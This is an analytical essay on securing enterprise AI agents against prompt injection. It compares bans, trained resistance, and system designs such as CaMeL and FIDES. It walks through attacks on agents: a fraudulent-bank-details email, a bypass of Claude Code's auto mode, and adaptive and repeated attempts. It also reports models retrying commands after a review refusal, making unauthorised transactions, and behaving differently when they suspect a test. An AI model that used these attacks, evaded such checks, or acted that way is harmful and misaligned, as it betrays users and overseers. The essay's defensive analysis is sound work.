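Critics of bans reply that employees will use agents anyway and hide them. Okta, for example, argues that blocking alone drives use "further underground". In its survey, 68% of respondents saw at least some unsanctioned use of AI, and the most common response to finding it was to block access (35%). However, Okta does not compare hidden use at firms that do and don't block access.

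Okta's survey compares firms by the maturity of their controls. Extensive unsanctioned use was more common at firms in the least mature group (25%) than in the whole sample (13%), and no firm in the most mature group reported trouble identifying and stopping a rogue agent. But respondents placed their own firms in these groups, and Okta defined the top group as firms with real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, so firms in that group will naturally report less trouble finding and stopping agents.

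*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes confidential interviews that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Some organisations still used review processes built for six-month projects, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. AWS concluded that policy was pushing such experiments "underground". AWS sells AI services, so it too has an interest in faster approval. The interviews concern slow approval rather than refusal, though teams that won't wait a month may not accept a permanent refusal either.

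Hidden use of AI in general is common. Chris Sedore, the chief information officer of Boston University, told AWS that 40% to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, with "some of it going rogue". Gomez reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. Cyberhaven (2026), which sells data protection, found that 39.7% of data movements into AI tools involved sensitive data. That count includes prompts and pasted text, so much of it reflects people sharing information with AI tools rather than agents taking actions.

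Suppose that a ban leaves a share *s* of the agents in use, all of them now hidden, and that a hidden agent carries *h* times the expected harm of a supervised one. Compared with approving and supervising every agent, the ban reduces total harm only if

*s* × *h* < 1

If 30% of agents stay in use despite a ban, the ban increases overall risk only when a hidden agent is more than 3.3 times as dangerous as a supervised one. That is possible, since nobody restricts a hidden agent's access or notices when it misbehaves. But hidden use alone doesn't make a ban counterproductive, and none of the surveys measures the share of agents that stay in use (*s*) or the relative danger of hidden ones (*h*). A firm could make its ban more likely to reduce risk by enforcing it technically, for example by blocking outside connections to company accounts, because a written rule alone will leave *s* high.

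### How quickly Muse and Dots reached company data

The best available figures on unapproved agents come from Jazz, a security company. Lorica reports that in Jazz's data, Muse "touched corporate data" at 6% of companies on the day it launched, 8 September 2026, and at 39% within six weeks, even though Wardle disclosed the flaw in its Mac app during that time. Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks.

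These percentages are hard to interpret because Lorica gives neither the number of companies nor the test for deciding that an agent had touched their data. Jazz said in its launch press release that its product was running at "dozens of customer environments". If the sample were 50 companies, 6% would be three and 39% about 20. Companies that buy such a product may also differ from those that don't. Jazz sells DLP software, and its *DLP should know better* promotes that software as a replacement for older DLP that "was built to fail", so alarming figures help its sales. The figures also count companies, not people, so one curious employee might be enough to put a large company in the total.

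They also don't show that bans fail, because Lorica doesn't say which of the companies had prohibited Muse. But they suggest that a firm may have very little time to decide. If a security committee meets monthly, an agent could already be connected to company data before the committee first discusses it.

OpenAI launched Dots inside ChatGPT, which 85% of the companies had already approved. A firm with a list of approved products could therefore acquire a new agent without anyone installing a new product. A rule against agents has to cover capabilities, such as sending email or making purchases without supervision, and someone has to check whether approved products have gained them.

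### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon's ban on Muse applied to shoppers' agents on Amazon.com, not to the tools Amazon's own staff may use. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove its agent from the site, and blocked it after Meta declined. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. But Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the dispute in a wider contest over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying, which would give Amazon a commercial reason to block Muse even if the agent were perfectly secure.

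A federal court in California had already considered a similar conflict between Amazon and Perplexity, another maker of AI agents. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found at a preliminary stage that an agent may break the law if it continues to access accounts on a site that prohibits agents, even with the account holder's permission. The case went to appeal. If the reasoning is upheld, a firm that approves an invoice agent will also need to check whether its suppliers' websites allow agents to log in. Employers might use the same argument against the makers of personal agents that enter company systems, although a shopping site and an employer's mailbox may raise different legal questions.

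### What firms give up

A ban also burdens people outside the security team. Amazon engineers needed approval to use Claude Code for production work. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), they argued that the limits disrupted their work and slowed development. Amazon was promoting Kiro, its own coding tool, so security may not have been the main reason for the limits. The following month, after outages on its retail site, Amazon took a more selective approach. According to Fortune (2026), the executive Dave Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

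Neither account puts a figure on the lost work, but the invoice agent illustrates the comparison a firm would need to make. Suppose the agent saves 200 hours of clerical work a month, worth $40 an hour, so that banning it costs the firm $96,000 a year. Without a daily limit on payments, a manipulated agent could send out $490,000 in one night, as in the earlier example. Counting only direct losses, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of such a night is above about one in five each year. With the $20,000 daily limit, the firm would have to lose the full $20,000 almost five times a year before the ban saved money.

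The CISO doesn't know how likely such an attack is, but the limit makes the decision depend much less on that likelihood. The case for deploying an agent is weaker if it has access to customer records, because a firm can't cap reputational damage with a daily limit or recover data that a stranger has copied. The agencies therefore have good reason to single out sensitive data.

A firm loses little by refusing an agent that does the job badly. Lorica cites a nine-day experiment in which four always-on agents monitored six websites, and none caught much more than half of the new items. But agents are improving quickly, so a firm that refuses them for poor performance needs to review that decision often.

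### Objections that apply only to agents

Several of the complaints apply to almost any new software. Employees adopted cloud services without permission long before agents existed, a practice known as shadow IT. One executive told AWS that the AI version is ten times as large, but that is a difference of scale. Broad permissions, careless suppliers and compromised components are also familiar problems. A firm that blocks agents for these reasons alone should explain why it accepts the same risks from its other cloud software.

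The objection about speed also applies to conventional software, which can make thousands of payments in a minute, but a tester can examine that software's fixed rules beforehand. The invoice agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can check every sequence in advance.

Other objections concern how agents work. An agent may obey instructions in a supplier's email or decide to renew a subscription, which an ordinary accounting program won't do. An agent's faults are also harder to investigate. Engineers can often reproduce an ordinary program's fault by running it again with the same input, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when its prompts appear identical.

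These problems justify treating agents more strictly than other software, especially general-purpose agents, whose tasks a firm can't list in advance. A CISO therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse to connect one to the payment system.

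## The case for relying on models that resist manipulation

Most objections that apply only to agents concern the model. If developers could train a model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions and kept to its task, firms would have much less reason to refuse to use it.

Relying on models that resist manipulation is attractive because the developer does the work once and every customer benefits in every workflow, including tasks that nobody listed in advance. For example, an accounts department doesn't need a rule about lapsed subscriptions if its agent won't sign contracts when its task is to pay invoices.

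A resistant model could also stop attacks that fixed rules tend to miss because detecting them requires interpreting the text. For example, a payment that leaks a confidential price in its reference field passes every check on the account and the amount, and a phishing email can plant false bank details in an assistant's summary without the assistant taking any forbidden action.

The model also doesn't have to be perfect, since firms already trust employees who sometimes fall for fraud. Pant and colleagues' argument about instructions and data rules out a perfect guarantee, but a CISO might still accept a low enough failure rate. The dispute is therefore about how low the rate is and whether it stays low when attackers try to raise it.

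### How developers build resistance

Developers train the model to rank instructions by their source. A typical ranking puts the developer's instructions above the user's request and gives no authority to text that a tool returns. In training, the model works on tasks where instructions from these sources conflict. A user might ask for a summary of an invoice that contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. Training reinforces responses that summarise the invoice and discourages those that forward the mail. After many such examples, the model should apply the ranking to conflicts that were not in its training.

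OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, reports that the model scored 99.99% on tests where a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. But ranking instructions only helps if the model correctly identifies who wrote each passage. Ye and colleagues found that models judge this mainly from the style of the text, so an attacker can try to pass as a manager by writing like one.

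People can't write enough attacks by hand to cover what criminals might try, so developers also train models against generated attacks, as OpenAI does with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In this training, one model writes an injection and the target model attempts a task that contains it. The target is then trained on the attacks that succeeded, and the attacker has to find new ones.

The training must also include ordinary tasks, because a model could defeat every injection by ignoring whatever its tools return. An invoice agent that did this would be useless, since it has to take the amount and due date from the supplier's document. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that many published defences scored well on existing tests by suppressing outside content, but did badly on tasks that required the agent to act on what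 it read. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong protection with high usefulness and low delay.

Further protection comes from classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that scans web pages, files and tool results before the agent uses them. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning to the agent's input.

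Warning about a suspicious email makes more sense than blocking it when most flagged emails are genuine. Suppose an accounts mailbox receives 10,000 emails a month, two of them malicious, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 100 genuine emails and at most two malicious ones. Blocking them all would delay a hundred suppliers, while a mistaken warning does little harm. Input classifiers can also suffer from unsuitable training data. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) point out that open-source ones learn from chat conversations, which look quite different from the records that business software returns.

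The last layer is a second model that examines actions before they run. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and compares them with what the user asked for. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval.

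In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action without needing a rule about billing roles. Supporters of this approach value this kind of flexibility.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. Auto-review works properly only if the agent accepts a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

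Unlike a reference monitor, an action checker is another model making a judgement, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to test resistance to indirect prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%, so about one attack in 480 succeeded. This result may not carry over to other kinds of attacker, because Astra also trained against attacks from the GPT-Red programme.

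The figure is higher for attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, runs a public contest in which people try to hijack agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that some attempts succeeded against every model. Gray Swan then built a benchmark from 1,810 of the contest's attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

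The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If each GPT-Red attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3% of the time. So the attacks from Gray Swan's contest were probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own. They date from April 2026 or earlier, so nobody had designed them for Astra.

Anthropic's results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a firm that runs the model in a different harness may not get the same protection.

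Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5, but a VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found no published injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November 2026, includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best score in the outside test described below.

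The laboratories have also made progress in stopping agents from exceeding their task when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so they don't predict how often an invoice agent would make an unauthorised payment. The results suggest that better training can reduce the renewal problem as well as injection.

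Models may also behave better in tests than at work because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards. In 43% of transcripts from a general audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The audit did not concern prompt injection, and the finding doesn't show whether the model became more or less careful. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, however, every figure above looks better than it should.

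### FrontierBreach

In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacks were designed to cause serious harm, such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor uses deterministic verification, which normally means that a program checks for definite evidence that the attack worked, without using a second model to judge the result.

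Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon later, and the average excludes it.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
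| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The differences between models are more useful to a firm than the average, because it will deploy only one or two of the 21. Attacks succeeded about 38 times as often against Grok 4.5 as against Gemini 4 Carbon, so the choice of model is a major security decision. Newer models also did much better than their predecessors. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. These improvements are good evidence for the view that training will solve most of the problem.

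The ranking of the leading models is much less certain because their margins of error overlap. Opus 5 did better than Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark but slightly worse on this test. A firm that relied on only one of these tests to choose between them could easily pick the wrong model.

PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", and in such tests k usually means the number of times each case runs. Every score is a multiple of 1/210, which would fit 42 cases run five times each, with every run counted separately. On that reading, 10.0% for Fable 5.2 means 21 successes in 210 runs. But the scores would also fit 210 cases, each counted as a success if any of five runs succeeded. A score of 10.0% would then correspond to only about 2% per run, if the runs were independent. The first reading seems more natural, but it also implies that the margins of error are too narrow, because five runs of one case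 provide less information than runs of five different cases.

PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often an average attack succeeds, but criminals also keep the attacks that work, so the bias isn't entirely a defect. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, and the results could differ at other settings.

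Dingeto and Leeney of StackOne Technologies got even higher attack success rates in June 2026 with subtler attacks. Their benchmark has 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, in which the user's request doesn't make clear exactly what the agent may do. Attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time against eight models with no added classifier. An attack that fits an ambiguous request is harder to recognise than one that contradicts a clear request. Employees often make ambiguous requests, especially to general-purpose agents.

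### The auto mode tests

Claude Code's auto mode is the best example of how much a result depends on the test. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and in October it extended the change to most Claude apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test the protection against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and in a real setting a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's Auto-review on, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no review.

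The Claude models resisted attacks almost as well without auto mode. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average across the latest models, which would fit two successes in 2,160 attempts. So the models' training accounts for most of the resistance, and attacks succeeded too rarely without auto mode for the test to show much benefit from adding it.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the action checker more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker at first missed 12% of the attacks. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. In a separate study, the checker blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while people who saw the same commands stopped 13.6%.

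Layers are appealing because, if they fail independently, their failure rates multiply. If the model lets through 0.09% of attacks and the checker misses 7%, about one attack in 16,000 would succeed. But if the attack that deceives the model also looks innocent to the checker, the second layer adds almost nothing.

The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He was particularly worried about harmful software packages that an agent might install during an apparently normal task.

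Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger, who had found most of the eleven attacks compared earlier, published his own test under the name wunderwuzzi. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports success rates of 60–80% against Opus 5 in auto mode. The user in the test asked only for a summary of a website, but in successful attacks the attacker's code ran on the user's computer.

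The website presented material that took some effort to read and included a suspicious program for reading it, but never told the agent to do anything harmful. The agent correctly refused to run that program and wrote its own instead. The attacker had planned for this apparently safe choice. The agent ran its code among files the attacker had supplied, which caused one of those files to run as well.

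Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. The attack exploited the model's working environment. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode's checker, which had allowed the process to start, blocked the attempt.

The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded, and it had tuned them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Rehberger built one attack for the product he was testing and measured how reliably it worked. His attack also contained no planted instructions, so a defence that looks for them had little to find. Each step looked reasonable by itself, so the model and the checker missed the attack for the same reason.

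Rehberger describes his sample as small, so the 60–80% figure is only a rough estimate. It also doesn't measure how many other attacks of this sort exist. But a criminal needs only one reliable attack, because it can be used against every firm that runs the same product. A model that resists manipulation protects every workflow at once, but a weakness in it also exposes them all. A fraud that deceives one accounts clerk, by contrast, may not deceive the next.

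Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "informative". According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attacker who combines harmless-looking steps, and the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on network access. So Anthropic, which has some of the best published results, does not recommend relying on the model alone.

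### Attackers who adapt

Rehberger's test was a small example of an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the defence in use. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made the general case for such tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They examined 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

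The difference arises because attackers can study a defence after its developer publishes it and try variations until something works. A test with a fixed list of old attacks reverses this order, since the defender has already had a chance to learn from the list.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness across the research they surveyed. Of the 37 papers on attacks, 14 used automated methods to search for effective wording, but researchers still tested defences mainly against known, hand-written attack patterns. The survey warns that this produces a "false sense of security".

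*The Attacker Moves Second* tested defences from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made automated attackers part of their training, so its results don't show that an adaptive attacker would succeed 90% of the time against GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Finding a working attack has probably become slower and more expensive. This helps because many criminals will move on to an easier target. But a payment system is valuable enough to attract skilled attackers, and an attack success rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about what they could do.

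### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can become a high one if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that a single attack fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A hundred attacks have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 1%, and about a 10% chance if *p* is 0.1%. A supplier's email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make a hundred attempts.

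The formula also shows how little a test with no successes can prove. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in eighteen. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. Trajectory Labs used only 72 different scenarios, so its evidence is weaker than 720 independent attempts would provide.

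Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise it again, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. For example, VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% by the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

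Dependence can also favour the attacker. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so *p* rises as the attempts continue. But a firm that notices the early failures can block the sender. Which effect is larger depends on what each side can see, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

*p* is the chance that an attack succeeds. Every case in these benchmarks contains an attack, but most invoices do not, so a 10% attack success rate doesn't mean that one invoice in ten leads to fraud. To estimate the actual risk, a firm also needs to know how many attacks arrive, and incident reports are a poor guide to that.

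Whether the invoice agent is worth deploying depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. Suppose that it receives 24 malicious emails a year and that each successful attack costs the full $490,000 from the earlier example. OpenAI's own test puts *p* for GPT-6 Astra at 0.21%, which implies an expected loss of about $25,000 a year. FrontierBreach puts it at 7.6% for the same model, which implies about $890,000. The agent saves $96,000 a year in clerical work, so it is worth deploying on OpenAI's estimate but not on FrontierBreach's. The break-even rate is about 0.8%.

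If the payment service imposes a $20,000 daily limit and each successful attack causes one day's loss, expected losses fall to about $1,000 or $36,000, depending on which test is used. The agent is worth having in either case, so the firm no longer needs to know which test to believe. A more resistant model still saves it money.

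## The case for a general security design around the model

The daily payment limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Some researchers want to protect everything an agent does this way, with a single design that firms can reuse for any task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security from outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs. Training a model to resist manipulation still helps, but the firm's security should not depend on it.

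A security design around the model works regardless of why the model misbehaves. An injected instruction, a misread amount and a flaw in training can all lead to the same forbidden payment, and a rule against that payment blocks it in all three cases. By this standard, an agent is secure if every forbidden action fails, even when an attacker fully controls its model.

### A check on every action

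The model stays outside the trusted computing base, and so do most tools and whatever they return. Security therefore depends on the reference monitor that checks the model's requests.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the reference monitor to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study required the monitor to check every access, to be impossible for attackers to alter, and to be small enough for people to verify.

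Checking every access is difficult because an agent often has several routes to the same result. Suppose a firm monitors its payment tool but also gives the agent a browser logged in to the bank. The agent could then pay through the bank's website without any check. The firm could split the monitoring between programs, checking tool calls at one gateway and network traffic at another, as long as the two together cover every route.

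The monitor must also be predictable, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* opposes using a second language model for the job. Nobody can specify exactly which actions such a model will allow, so nobody can prove that it follows the policy. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

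But a simple monitor lacks context. If it receives only a request to pay $900 to a certain account, it can't determine whether the account number came from the firm's vendor database or a stranger's email. Researchers have therefore designed agents that track where their data came from.

### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives outside content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

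Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller shows it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but it would never reach the model that can act.

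The controller can safely pass some answers back. If the quarantined model must choose between "invoice", "reminder" and "other", ordinary software can confirm that its answer is one of those words, none of which can contain a new instruction.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind also pointed out that an attacker who can't change the agent's steps may still be able to change the data those steps use. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. If an attacker has altered the notes, the agent follows the right steps but sends the document to the wrong person.

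### CaMeL and the changed bank details

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It sees no outside text while doing so.
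2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a fixed format, such as an address or an amount.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

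Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier called Harlow Paper. The program fetches Harlow's latest email, extracts the amount and bank account, and makes the payment. But the email comes from a fraudster posing as Harlow, and the bank details are false. The email contains no instruction to the agent, so ignoring injected instructions would not stop the attack. The quarantined model correctly extracts the false account number, and the interpreter tags it as coming from the email.

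*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes the payment rule that CaMeL uses in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks on agents. Only the user may specify the recipient, and the recipient must be allowed to see every detail of the payment. The table applies this rule to several emails the agent might receive.

| What the email contains | Result | Reason |
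|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the whole mailbox | Blocked | The program has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools |
| A fraudster's bank account | Blocked | The recipient came from an email |
| The supplier's real bank account | Blocked | The recipient came from an email |
| An inflated amount | Allowed | The rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from |
| A false warning that ends up in a clerk's summary | Allowed | CaMeL controls actions and doesn't check whether text is true |

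Blocking payments to the real account is a serious problem, because suppliers normally put their bank details on invoices. The firm can solve it by having the program look up Harlow's account in the vendor database and setting the policy to trust that database. The account number in the email then never reaches the payment tool. But if an employee has already copied the fraudster's details into the database, perhaps after reading a misleading AI summary, CaMeL will pay the fraudster.

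Preventing the inflated payment requires a stricter rule. Nikolaou and colleagues give one that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice agent would then have to take the amount from the purchase order.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, also checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a firm could require every path to a payment to include a comparison with a purchase order. If the program breaks this rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model an offending path so that the model can correct the program. CaMeL alone examines one call at a time, so it would detect a missing comparison only when the agent tried to pay.

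CaMeL would probably also prevent the unauthorised subscription renewal, because a program written to pay one invoice should contain no step for signing contracts. If the subscription lapses, the payment fails, as it would with conventional software.

### How labels combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

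When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are trusted. Its permitted readers are the people allowed to read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read an order, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both.

A policy can use these labels to allow a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the values involved are trusted. It can also let data leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. On its own, this confidentiality rule wouldn't stop an attacker from taking over the agent, but it would limit where the agent could send secrets.

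Language models make labelling difficult because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an invoice agent has read one supplier's email, everything it produces afterwards counts as untrusted, including a request to pay a different supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", where almost everything ends up with every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Researchers could try to measure each input's influence, for example by removing it and seeing whether the agent's actions change, but the problem remains open.

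These checks severely reduce an agent's usefulness. When Costa and colleagues added them to an ordinary agent tested on AgentDojo, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service.

### Controlled exceptions

FIDES restores some of this usefulness by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. Trusted data stays visible, so the planner loses less information than if FIDES hid everything.

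Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. It can then query the isolated model and restrict the answer to a fixed set of options. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold the malicious instructions that free text could contain. For example, the planner could have the isolated model check whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

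The policy can then permit actions based on that yes-or-no answer, even though it came from untrusted text. An attacker may be able to control the answer, so what it can trigger matters as much as how short it is. A false "yes" to "Does this email contain an invoice?" would only start the usual checks, but a false "yes" to "Has a manager approved this payment?" could release the money.

Information-flow control has two established kinds of exception. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification permits a particular release of confidential data. The invoice agent's policy might endorse an emailed account number that exactly matches the one on file for that supplier. It might also declassify a price when the agent replies to the supplier who quoted it.

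Proof of who sent a message can support an exception but shouldn't grant one automatically. A digital signature can show that an email came from Harlow's account, but a criminal may have taken it over. People can also approve exceptions one at a time, though Willison warns that users who get constant requests may start approving everything.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for their main tests. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

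| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but with them, none succeeded against either agent once the researchers had corrected cases that AgentDojo misjudged.

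Averaged equally across the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with checks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them, so FIDES recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completing 68% of the travel tasks. Current models are stronger still, so these figures may understate what FIDES could do now.

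The security result depends partly on how the researchers labeled data fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A firm doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it may mislabel some.

CaMeL lost less usefulness in its creators' own tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no successful attacks of the kinds that CaMeL is meant to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Among the defences that Wang and colleagues tested, those that control an agent's execution had a similar overhead, up to three times the baseline.

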